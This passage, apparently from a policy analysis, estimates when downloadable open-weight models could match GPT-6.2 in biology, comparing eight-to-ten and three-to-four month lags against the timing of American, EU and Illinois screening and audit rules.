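On that measure, open-weight models could still match GPT-6.2 before these protections are fully in place. The longest general estimate puts open-weight models eight to ten months behind closed ones. If that lag holds for biology, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 by about September 2027, a month before the American screening policy is fully in force. If the lag is closer to three or four months, such a model will be available by about March 2027, possibly before the EU adopts its screening law and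 long before Illinois requires its first audit.
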